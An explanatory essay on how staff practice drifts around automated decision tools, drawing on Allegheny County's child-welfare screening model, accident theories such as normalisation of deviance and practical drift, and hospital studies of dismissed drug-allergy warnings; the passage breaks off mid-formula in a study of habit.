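# How automated decision systems change the institutions that use them: overrides, records and queues over months of routine use

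## What can change around a decision system after launch

A decision system is software that scores, ranks, flags or decides cases, together with the staff and rules that act on its output. Hospitals use such systems to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and child-protection agencies to sort reports of neglect. The software may stay the same for months or years after launch, but the people around it usually adjust. They learn which warnings they can ignore, which boxes on a form change the score and which cases can wait. These adjustments can add up to drift, a slow change in practice that nobody decided on as a whole. Drift can do harm, but it can also mean that experienced staff are getting better at working with an imperfect tool, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which is happening.

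### One report, from phone call to retraining

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a fairly complete example. Since August 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores incoming reports for risk.

Suppose a teacher calls about a nine-year-old who comes to school hungry and unwashed. Under Pennsylvania law, the county must investigate allegations of abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool is meant to inform that choice. The call screener writes down the account, picks the types of allegation from a fixed list, searches the county's records and adds the other members of the household to the file. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process,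 and the county received 15,768 reports in 2017.

One click then produces a score from 1 to 20, taken from the highest-scoring child on the report. It reflects the model's estimate of the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. High and low scores can also set a default, which is what happens to a case if no one acts. In the version the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, the default is "screen in", meaning investigate, if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 is in the home. It is "screen out" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven years old. Other cases have no default, and the score is one piece of information among many.

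Suppose the nine-year-old's family scores 19. The screener writes a recommendation and sends the case to a supervisor, who decides. Passing a case to a more senior person for decision is called escalation. This hotline escalates every report, whereas other organisations may escalate only doubtful ones. The supervisor may notice that much of the score comes from a father who is in jail and has no contact with the child, and may screen the report out, giving a written reason. This is an override, a human decision that goes against the system's recommendation or dismisses its warning. The override rate is the share of recommendations or warnings that staff override.

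The county records the allegations, the score, the decision and the reason for any override. If the supervisor lets the default stand, the case goes to an investigator and waits its turn. The investigator never sees the score. Cases also wait earlier, at the screeners' desks. The queue discipline is the rule, written or habitual, that determines which waiting case staff handle next.

Months or years later, developers use the stored records to retrain the model. Allegheny County re-estimated its model and applied new weights in July 2019, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023). But the records depend on earlier decisions. The first version of the tool predicted removal from home for children whose reports staff screened in, and a further call to the hotline for children whose reports they screened out. The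 county cannot find out what an investigation would have led to in a home that nobody visited. Outcomes that an agency learns only for the cases an earlier decision caused someone to examine are called selective labels. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) notes that, in hotline screening generally, an investigation can also alter what happens to the family afterwards. That can change the outcome the model is meant to predict. The result can be a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data or conduct that later shape its output.

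### Where practice can shift

After a decision system launches, staff may change how they decide whether to override it, how they enter data and how they choose the next case. The Allegheny hotline offers some evidence on all three.

Staff who work with a tool for long enough come to share an override norm, an often unwritten expectation about when an override is acceptable. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. Staff described monthly meetings where an analytics team reviewed how often supervisors had overridden the high-risk default. They did not know whether there was an official limit, but sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one, and some said they occasionally went along with the score against their own judgement.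 They also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they had stopped expecting their feedback to improve it. These accounts come from 13 people and are not backed by a count of overrides, but they describe how a norm can tighten without anyone ordering fewer overrides.

The norm for how closely staff follow the score can also change through turnover. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived. If that difference lasts, ordinary turnover would gradually raise agreement with the score even if no individual changed their habits.

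Changes in data collection are harder to observe from outside. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues about entering fewer allegation types when a full list seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Others ran the score with and without a particular relative to see how it changed. They had to guess how the model worked because the county had told staff little about it, to discourage them from gaming it. One worker's account does not establish a general habit, but if the practice spread, the records would gradually come to mean something different from those the developers used to train the model.

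The best-documented case concerns the queue. In late 2017, staff turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls overwhelmed screeners at the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. They stopped following the full procedure and used only the referral information to sort reports into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some reports in the last pile turned out to be high-risk when someone ran the score, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers did not report the change, and the department had no monitoring that would have caught it and was, by its own account, lucky to notice. It then brought in extra support so that staff could return to the procedure, and gave supervisors tools to follow the flow of cases.

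A change in one part of the process affects the others. When staff sort reports before scoring them, they have partly made up their minds by the time they see the score, and any report they dismiss unscored is never counted as an override. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe efforts in 2019 to speed up processing, partly because of reports that staff would probably have screened out before seeing a score. Data entry can have a similar effect. If a screener leaves out an allegation and the score is 17 instead of 18, no high-risk default appears and the supervisor has nothing to override, so the override rate falls even though nobody's judgement of the family has changed.

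Overrides also affect the queue, because every report that a supervisor screens in takes up a caseworker's time. One screener guessed that following the tool on every case would require at least 50% more caseworkers, and Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening them. Capacity seems to have limited the number of investigations from the start. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but after launch they screened in more of the highest-scoring reports and fewer of the low- and moderate-scoring ones. With a fixed number of investigators, following the tool more closely on high-scoring reports means fewer investigations, or longer waits, for lower-scoring ones.

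### Changes that are not drift

Three other kinds of change can produce similar figures. One is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the world or its input data have changed. At Allegheny, the definitions and categories of behavioural-health diagnoses changed after the developers had built the first version, so some of the model's variables became much more or much less common than in the historical data. The scores would have got worse even if staff had behaved exactly as before. Drift can also change how staff behave, since those who see odd scores may begin to discount all of them.

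A launch-day fault is an error present from the beginning, so it is not an instance of drift. The first version of the tool had several. Some variables, for instance, drew on tables that staff would fill in only later in the process. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a fault that made database queries wrongly return zeros, which gave some families the wrong score. Staff overrode mistaken flags more often than flags in general. They screened in 66% of the reports that the computer flagged as high-risk, but only 57% of the flagged reports that a correct calculation would not have flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff benefited from still seeing the underlying records and from having learned the job without a score. They wonder whether later recruits would do as well, which is a question about drift.

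Announced policy changes are the most troublesome of the three because they often coincide with other changes. Before the tool existed, Allegheny's staff screened in 50.8% of the cases that the later model would have put in its high-risk group. In the period from late October 2019, they screened in 81.9%. The rise does not by itself show that staff had stopped thinking for themselves, because in the meantime the county had replaced the model, introduced new high-risk and low-risk defaults, changed how it handled reports about families with an open case, and widened the low-risk default from children of 12 and over to children of seven and over. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjust for what they can, which reduces the rise to 21 percentage points, but they say they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of the policies around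 it. The adjusted figure also includes any slow change in the override norm.

### Deference and disregard

Staff can drift towards deference, where they override the tool too rarely, or towards disregard, where they stop taking it into account. Deference often involves automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This leads to errors of omission, when staff miss a problem because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, when they act on a mistaken flag. Disregard can result from alert fatigue, where staff respond less to warnings because there are many of them or they repeat, or from algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

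Both patterns appear in child protection. Allegheny staff described growing agreement, whereas *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports partial disregard in Douglas County, Colorado. The study analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. This is drift only if they had once paid more attention to the scores.

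Disregarding a system's recommendation can be reasonable. Allegheny's supervisors often override the high-risk default for teenagers reported for missing school, and one supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that truancy does not put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. The county replies that hospital data confirm a raised risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, among the older children whom the model flags. They may both be right, because the hospital data concern the danger these teenagers face, while the supervisor has to judge whether a child-protection investigation is the right response. The county has also considered steering such teenagers towards other kinds of help.

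### Why an override rate alone proves little

"Override" means slightly different things in different systems. With a warning, such as a pop-up about a drug interaction, it means dismissing the message and carrying on, often with one click. With a risk score, it means deciding against the recommendation or default, so a mid-range score that recommends nothing cannot be overridden. With a request for approval, such as a software agent asking permission to run a command, it means refusing, and normally nothing happens until someone answers. An override rate of 5% therefore means something different in each setting.

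Even for a single flag, the override rate depends on which cases are counted. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed the automatic screen-in flag in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, an override rate of 39%. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply a rate of 34%, but they cover a partly different period and exclude reports on which staff had no discretion.

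The override rate does not show how many errors get through. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month. In month 1, 100 are wrong, and staff make 120 overrides, which catch 80 of the wrong ones. In month 12, staff make only 36 overrides, which catch 24 wrong ones. The developers may or may not have improved the tool in the meantime, so the number of errors that got through in month 12 is unknown.

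| | Month 1 | Month 12, improved tool | Month 12, unchanged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Overrides | 120 | 36 | 36 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 20 | 6 | 76 |
| Override rate | 12% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

If the tool has improved, staff still catch 80% of its errors and override less often because there is less to correct. If it has not, they catch 24%, and nearly four times as many errors pass as in month 1. The override rate is 3.6% either way, and two-thirds of the overrides are justified in every column, so a reviewer would have to check the recommendations that staff accepted to tell the two cases apart. A random hundred of the 964 accepted in month 12 would contain, on average, fewer than one error if the tool has improved and about eight if it has not.

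That check works only if someone can recognise a wrong recommendation. This may be possible for a drug interaction. But a child's risk score of 19 expresses a probability, so the child staying safely at home does not prove it wrong. If staff dismissed the report, there is also no investigation to compare the score with.

Each kind of evidence on drift has different limits. Activity logs record the number and timing of overrides, but seldom show whether they were right. Field studies can show why people have a habit, though they usually cover a few sites for a short time. Administrative records cover many cases over years, but they mix the effects of drift with those of policy changes. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, and a controlled test can isolate one cause under conditions simpler than those of daily work. Official inquiries can reconstruct who knew what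 and when, though they generally start from cases that ended badly.

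## Safety-engineering theories of gradual drift

Investigators of shipwrecks, plane crashes and chemical-plant accidents encountered drift long before public agencies began scoring phone calls. They often found that the equipment had worked as designed and most staff had behaved sensibly, yet the operation had moved far from what its designers had planned. Between 1983 and 2004, six researchers offered explanations that safety engineers still use. The explanations overlap, but they involve different causes, so there are different signs of each to look for in an organisation's records.

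### Pressure and small steps

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observes that no instruction settles everything about a job, so workers still choose how and when to do each part and try small variations. They tend to keep the variations that save effort, while managers favour whatever saves money. Rasmussen calls these two pressures gradients and compares the variations to the random jostling of gas molecules. Because the pressures are steady, the variations add up to a movement of practice away from the limits of excessive workload and bankruptcy and towards the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which an error or accident may follow.

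Drift can happen without anyone making a mistake. It is hard to see because hazardous operations usually have several layers of protection, and weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment from the shipyard, too many passengers, overloaded lorries, the design of the berths and time pressure. People in different parts of the business were each trying to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

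The steps can be very small, as *Why we need new accident models* (Dekker, 2004) shows for Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed off California in 2000 after a screw-and-nut assembly in its tail failed. The thread of the nut carried a load of about 5,000 pounds and would wear out without grease. When the aircraft's predecessor entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. After reports of unexpectedly fast wear, it also recommended measuring the wear every 3,600 hours, but both intervals grew over time.

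| | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Dekker calls this drift into failure. A longer interval immediately saves time and money that anyone can measure. It also causes a little extra wear that nobody sees. As long as planes keep landing safely, the last extension looks justified, and the next one starts from the new interval instead of the original 300 hours. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators shaped the maintenance standards, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks. Technicians did not have to keep their wear measurements, so no one had the series of readings that might have shown the thread thinning.

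Incident reports could not fill the gap, because what counted as an incident changed with the practice. Before 1985, going past 2,500 hours without a wear check could have counted as one, but by 1996 the approved schedule allowed almost four times as long. The mechanic who last greased the part worked at night with a headlamp, through access panels that barely had room for one hand. Dekker argues that nobody reports conditions like these when the job is always done that way.

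The screw recovered from the ocean floor fits this account less well. It showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A missed or badly done greasing may therefore have mattered as much as the longer schedule, although a single missed job would have mattered much less on a 300-hour schedule.

### Warnings that become routine

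The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, failed on an unusually cold day. Engineers had found damage to the seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online overview of these theories. Everyone concerned at NASA, the US space agency, knew about the damage, whereas nobody at Alaska Airlines had the readings.

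In her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a cycle she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage and officially treated it as a possible danger. They reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. At the next review, they compared any new damage with the damage they had accepted before. The standard moved a little each time, and NASA as an organisation did not notice how far.

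Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains why competent engineers found each decision reasonable. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such repair, a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra sealant. Other signals were weak, because the worst damage came in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became common, engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.

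The safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight with damaged seals had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of 14 such flights in a row returning safely would still have been 0.9^14, or about 23%. The record that NASA found reassuring was therefore compatible with a risk it would never knowingly have accepted.

Vaughan adds two features of the organisation. The first is a "culture of production", in which schedules and budgets shaped technical judgement at NASA. Managers still grounded the shuttle for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but they did not stop for a full analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second is what she calls structural secrecy. The way information travelled hid the seriousness of the problem from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone having to conceal it. Each launch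 went through four levels of review, but the upper levels relied on the project engineers' own analysis and so confirmed it. Staff who had followed every rule believed that they had done all they could for safety. A manager who reviews overrides using only the reasons that staff typed into the form would be in much the same position as NASA's upper reviewers.

### Parts that change separately

In 1994, two US Air Force fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Controllers on a surveillance plane were responsible for the airspace, and equipment for telling friend from enemy had partly failed.

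Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explains the shootdown by what he calls practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the whole operation, including rare moments when several units must act together. On most days the units work mostly separately, and some of the common rules get in the way, so each unit adapts them to its own work. The adapted rules cause no trouble, newcomers learn them as the normal way of working, and they eventually replace the written rules in practice. When an event makes the units depend on one another again, each follows its own version while expecting the others to follow the written one. The combination is dangerous, even though each unit's practice may be reasonable in its own setting.

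*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, treats the same shootdown as a loss of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety depends on control loops, in which a controller (a person, a computer or an agency) keeps a process within limits. The controller needs a goal, a way to act, an up-to-date picture of the process and feedback about what is happening. An accident can occur without any part breaking, because the controller's picture no longer matches the process. In the Black Hawk case, the surveillance officer believed her job was to track aircraft south of a certain line, but the controller for the area to the north believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too.

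Such mismatches often develop when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, a term she takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4, but its designers kept the older rocket's navigation software. Designers of early heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors then began to implant pacemakers in children. In both cases, something that had been safe became unsafe because its surroundings changed. The Allegheny tool's model drift fits this pattern, since it followed a change in the definitions of diagnoses. Leveson's theory treats model drift like a change in staff habits, because either can leave a controller with a false picture of the system.

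Researchers at MIT have applied Leveson's approach to software that advises clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They conclude that many failures arise from how the department governs and maintains the technology, as well as from the technology itself. They recommend new oversight roles and closer monitoring. Their work usefully extends the theory to decision systems, but it analyzes how things can go wrong and does not measure how often or how quickly clinicians' habits change.

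### The work that automation leaves behind

Only one of the six theories, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), requires a machine that takes over human work. It concerns industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it and must take over when something goes wrong. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection of tasks.

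Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can change a process setting smoothly with a few actions, but after a long period of only watching, they may overshoot and correct as an inexperienced operator does. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it. Operators who have only been watching also lack the detailed sense of the current situation that comes from working the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, and probably needs more skill than usual.

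People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more factors, and can at best judge whether its output looks acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which outputs are right.

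The decline can take a generation to appear. In 1983 the people monitoring automated plants were often former manual operators, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later recruits would not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same worry about the Allegheny screeners who had learned the job without a score. People get less practice as automation improves, so the operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. *AI and the ironies of automation* draws a parallel with present-day office work in which AI agents do most of the tasks and a person monitors them.

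Automation does not always make people passive, at least at first. In one study that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators kept making every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

### What the theories predict for overrides, records and queues

The six researchers wrote mostly about plants, ships and aircraft, so the predictions below extend their arguments to decision systems.

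| | Overrides | Records | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Staff move towards whichever response takes less effort | Entries shrink to what the form requires | Staff prefer cases that are quick or count towards a target |
| Vaughan | Staff come to see a familiar warning as acceptable, and reviewers agree | Files openly cite earlier acceptances as a reason | Ambiguous cases wait, while clear emergencies still get attention |
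| Dekker | Thresholds and checks loosen through small, approved steps | Routine trouble goes unreported | The permitted wait grows a little at a time |
| Snook | Each team develops its own override norm | The same entry means different things in different teams | Cases get lost between teams |
| Leveson and colleagues | Staff rely on an outdated idea of what the tool does | Managers receive late, missing or misleading feedback | The number of flags changes but staffing does not |
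| Bainbridge | Staff catch fewer errors as their skills fade | Logs are complete, but staff fill them in without attention | People receive mainly the hardest cases |

In Rasmussen's theory, whether overrides rise or fall depends partly on how much effort they take. At the Allegheny hotline, a supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to give a reason in writing, while accepting it takes little effort at the time. The effort gradient therefore favours fewer overrides. When a pop-up warning disappears at one click, dismissing it is easier than reading it, so the gradient favours more overrides. Pressure to limit costs can work against the effort gradient. A shortage of investigators, for example, would encourage supervisors to override the high-risk default even though doing so takes more writing. To predict the direction, someone would have to find out in advance which pressure was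 stronger.

The theories also disagree about what people inside the organization know. In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers knew about the damaged seals and discussed them in formal reviews, but they had come to see the damage as acceptable, so better records of it would not have been enough. Alaska Airlines had no series of the readings that would have helped. In Snook's account, each unit knows its own practice but is wrong about the other units'. Bainbridge's operators may keep following every procedure exactly and still become less able to step in when the process goes wrong. An audit that compares conduct with the rulebook could detect Snook's kind of drift, but it would miss Bainbridge's and would probably approve what Vaughan describes.

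The theories differ in how well they fit the case of the Allegheny screeners, who began sorting reports into three piles in late 2017. Rasmussen's explanation fits well, because the staff were overwhelmed and sorting took less effort than the full procedure. Leveson's is relevant because feedback was missing, and the department noticed the change only by luck. Applying Vaughan's would require evidence that screeners had seen high-risk reports turn up in the lowest pile and had come to regard this as normal, and the department's account contains none. Bainbridge's explains little, because the trouble came from overwork rather than a lack of practice.

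### Hindsight and successful adaptation

All this evidence is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because most of the cases are accidents and the investigators knew the outcome. They could look back for every departure from procedure and present them as steps towards the accident. Rasmussen himself observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one.

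Finding such a departure after an accident means little without knowing how common it is in organisations that have had no accident. Suppose 95% of airlines that later have a crash have stretched their maintenance intervals in small steps, and so have 90% of airlines that never have one. Investigators would find the pattern after almost every crash, but it would hardly distinguish dangerous airlines from safe ones. This resembles the selective labels problem, because investigators closely examine only the organisations that have had accidents.

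Vaughan responds by reconstructing what people could see at the time. Her mixed, weak and routine signals describe the evidence as it reached the engineers before Challenger was lost. This approach is fairer to the engineers and explains their decisions better than carelessness would, but it does not provide a comparison with organisations that adapted in the same way and had no accident. Vaughan acknowledges a related problem in her account of NASA's reforms after 1986, where looking back after a second disaster draws attention to the reforms that failed and hides any accidents that the others prevented.

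The theory came closest to a successful prediction with that second disaster. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance matter. Vaughan had published her explanation of Challenger seven years before, and the official investigation found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. But the investigators compared their findings with Vaughan's, and she worked on the investigation's staff, so this was not an independent test. It also concerned the same agency and the same type of spacecraft.

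Another objection accepts that practice moves away from procedure but denies that this is usually dangerous. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that variation in how people work normally produces "a drift to success" as they learn to handle uncertainty. It also quotes Dekker, who helped to popularise the idea of drift into failure, as saying that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Industrial action offers good evidence for this view, because workers can slow or stop an organisation's work without walking out, simply by following every rule.

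Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job that managers and designers describe, from work as done, the job that people perform. French-speaking researchers were writing about the distinction by 1955. A gap between the two may mean that staff have become careless, or that the written procedure was never practical. An instruction to read every warning in full, for example, might leave a doctor no time for patients. Investigators who find a gap therefore still have to establish whether the work has become less safe.

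Defenders of drift theory can accept all of this. Rasmussen is concerned with movement towards a boundary, and he does not treat every departure from a rule as such movement. He even suggests that working close to a visible boundary may be safer than keeping a wide margin that wears away unpredictably. *Rasmussen and practical drift* adds that drift includes changes in how people see risk and set priorities, as well as breaches of procedure. This answer is good in principle, but applying it requires finding the boundary, which is often blurred and can move. For Allegheny's truancy cases, the county and its supervisors may not even agree on what kind of danger the boundary should mark.

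The most damaging objection to theories of drift is that they can explain every accident and so predict none. If a hard-pressed organisation has an accident, a proponent can say it had drifted to the boundary, and if it has none, that it has perhaps not drifted far enough yet. Rasmussen comes close to this when he writes that if someone had prevented the immediate cause of an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later, a claim that no observation could easily refute. Dekker adds to the difficulty by arguing that in very safe industries, accidents grow out of normal work and not out of reported incidents. If he is right, critics cannot use a low number of incidents as evidence against drift.

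These theories are better used to predict changes in practice than to predict accidents. Both Rasmussen and Dekker recommend studying normal work before anything goes wrong. This is easier with decision systems than it was in aviation, because the software often records every case, including the vast majority that end without incident. Researchers can then compare offices, years and types of warning without waiting for a disaster to study.

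### What would count against drift

A fair test for drift compares current practice with practice at launch, or with another standard that does not change as staff habits change. Alaska Airlines instead compared each new maintenance interval with the last one, and NASA compared new damage with damage it had already accepted. An organisation that judges this year's overrides by last year's norm may likewise find nothing wrong in any single year.

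The simplest evidence against drift would be a change that happened all at once, on the date of a written decision meant to produce it, because that would be policy, even if bad policy. It would also count against Rasmussen's theory if staff faced heavy pressure to save time for several years and their practice stayed the same or moved towards the option that took more effort. A few such organisations would not refute the theory, since Rasmussen allows for opposing pressures such as safety campaigns. But if practice moved against the pressure to save time and effort as often as with it, the theory would explain little.

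The useful evidence for normalisation is how staff judge the same warnings at different times. Suppose reviewers rate a set of warnings in the first month, and three years later new reviewers rate the same set without knowing the earlier ratings. If the new reviewers find the warnings just as serious, Vaughan's mechanism is probably not at work, even if the override rate has doubled. The tool may be producing more false alarms. If they find the warnings less serious, that supports her account, though they may have learned from experience that the warnings were unreliable. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires knowing what happened in the cases that triggered the warnings.

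Snook's theory implies that norms should diverge faster between teams that rarely work together than between teams that work together every day. It would count against the theory if isolated teams kept the same norms as the rest, or if their differences caused no extra trouble when they had to cooperate. Leveson's theory implies that failures should cluster when one part of a system has changed and the others have not yet adapted. The theory would be weaker if failures were just as common in long, stable periods. To test this, a researcher would have to list the relevant changes before looking at the failures, because someone can almost always find a recent change to blame afterwards.

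Bainbridge's theory is the easiest to test because it is a claim about ability. People who have relied on a system for years should do worse without it than they once did, or worse than similar people who kept practising. Such a test also avoids much of the argument over hindsight, since the examiner can choose tasks with known answers in advance.

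## Hospital records of dismissed warnings and fading skill

Hospitals hold some of the longest records of overrides. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and shows a warning if one of its rules applies. It then logs the warning and what the doctor did next. Most of the logs discussed here come from rule-based software that hospitals ran between 2001 and 2018, so the override rates do not describe current products. But the logs cover a large amount of ordinary work, so hindsight distorts them less than it distorts accident reports.

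### A decade of allergy warnings

The longest series comes from two large Boston hospitals. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) analysed 611,192 drug-allergy warnings about inpatients from 2004 to 2013. Staff overrode 83.3% of the warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a steeper rise in another series, from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, though the 2001 figure is based on only 105 warnings.

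The rise in overrides at the Boston hospitals could mean that staff came to disregard warnings more over time, but it could also reflect a change in the warnings themselves. The hospitals made only small additions to the rules, though the mix of drugs shifted over the years. Narcotic painkillers such as morphine set off 48% of the warnings in the study, compared with about a third at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s, and staff overrode narcotic warnings more often than others (88.7% against roughly 84%). That difference is too small to explain much of the rise, since even if the narcotic share had grown from a third to a half within the decade, it would have added less than one percentage point to the override rate.

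Repeated warnings could explain more of the increase. Staff overrode 77.4% of first-time warnings and 89.7% of repeats. Allergies stay on file and patients come back, so repeats can become more common without any doctor becoming less careful. But the share of repeats would have had to grow by about 35 percentage points to explain the whole increase. That would be a very large shift, so staff probably also changed how they responded to warnings.

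Staff almost certainly read at least some of the warnings, because their override rate depended heavily on the drug ordered. For patients with a recorded allergy to Percocet, a painkiller that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen, staff overrode 94.5% of warnings when the doctor ordered hydromorphone, a related drug. They overrode 37.1% when the order was for the same two ingredients as Percocet.

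Staff had to type a reason for each override, and Topaz and colleagues sorted 284,858 of these reasons from one of the hospitals. In half of them, staff wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. Nearly a third of the reasons were too vague to classify, and some were a single letter. This is roughly what Rasmussen's theory predicts for records, since typing one letter is enough to complete the form and takes less effort than an explanation. A reviewer may therefore learn very little even from a complete set of override reasons.

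More worryingly, staff overrode 74.1% of the warnings in which the drug exactly matched the recorded allergen and the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some of those records were probably wrong, because hospitals often keep outdated allergy lists, but the logs do not show how many.

The problem has persisted with newer software. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors and other prescribers at a large academic medical centre in the south-eastern United States overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023. Only 9.7% of the warnings involved an exact match between the drug and the recorded allergen. The figures come from a different hospital, so they do not extend the Boston trend. They do show that the override rate is a limited measure of drift, because a rate of 98.9%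 can barely rise even if staff become much more careless.

### The same doctors over 18 months

The staff of the Boston hospitals changed over the decade, so turnover may account for some of the rise. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, largely avoided this problem by including only doctors who had written drug orders in every month of the study. The study covered 993 doctors and 2.7 million warnings at a Seoul hospital from July 2016 to December 2017. The hospital introduced a new record system in 2016.

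The designers of the Seoul system had tried to make warnings less of a nuisance. The doctor saw a coloured message under the line where they were typing the order, rather than a pop-up window, and could carry on without clicking. Cha and colleagues counted an override when the doctor left the order unchanged. The overall override rate was 61.9%, which is low for this kind of software, but the comparison with pop-ups is uncertain because overrides are defined differently.

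Even with the quieter design, the override rate still began to rise at about month 12. The average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12 months. The rate rose across the hospital, but it rose more among trainees and junior specialists than among professors, and more among doctors who received more warnings.

Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year of use, doctors may have become both familiar with the system and tired of it. But the later warnings may also have been less useful, because the number of warnings rose at about the same time and the supplier updated the drug database every month. The study also compares a full year with a July-to-December period, when patients may have had different illnesses. Nobody checked whether the additional overrides were mistakes. The study is good evidence that the same doctors' behaviour can change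 after a stable first year, but weak evidence about the cause.

### Habit

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tested one possible reason, that dismissing a warning becomes automatic. They studied one new reminder at a hospital campus in Singapore from its introduction in March 2017 to December 2018. It warned doctors when a patient had had a urinary catheter in place for a long time and was at risk of infection. A doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the reminder. A dismissed reminder came back whenever the doctor reopened the patient's record. The 1,152 doctors in the logs dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 reminders.

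Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit strength, H, which started at zero and changed after every reminder:

H(next) = H(now) + α × (a − H(now))

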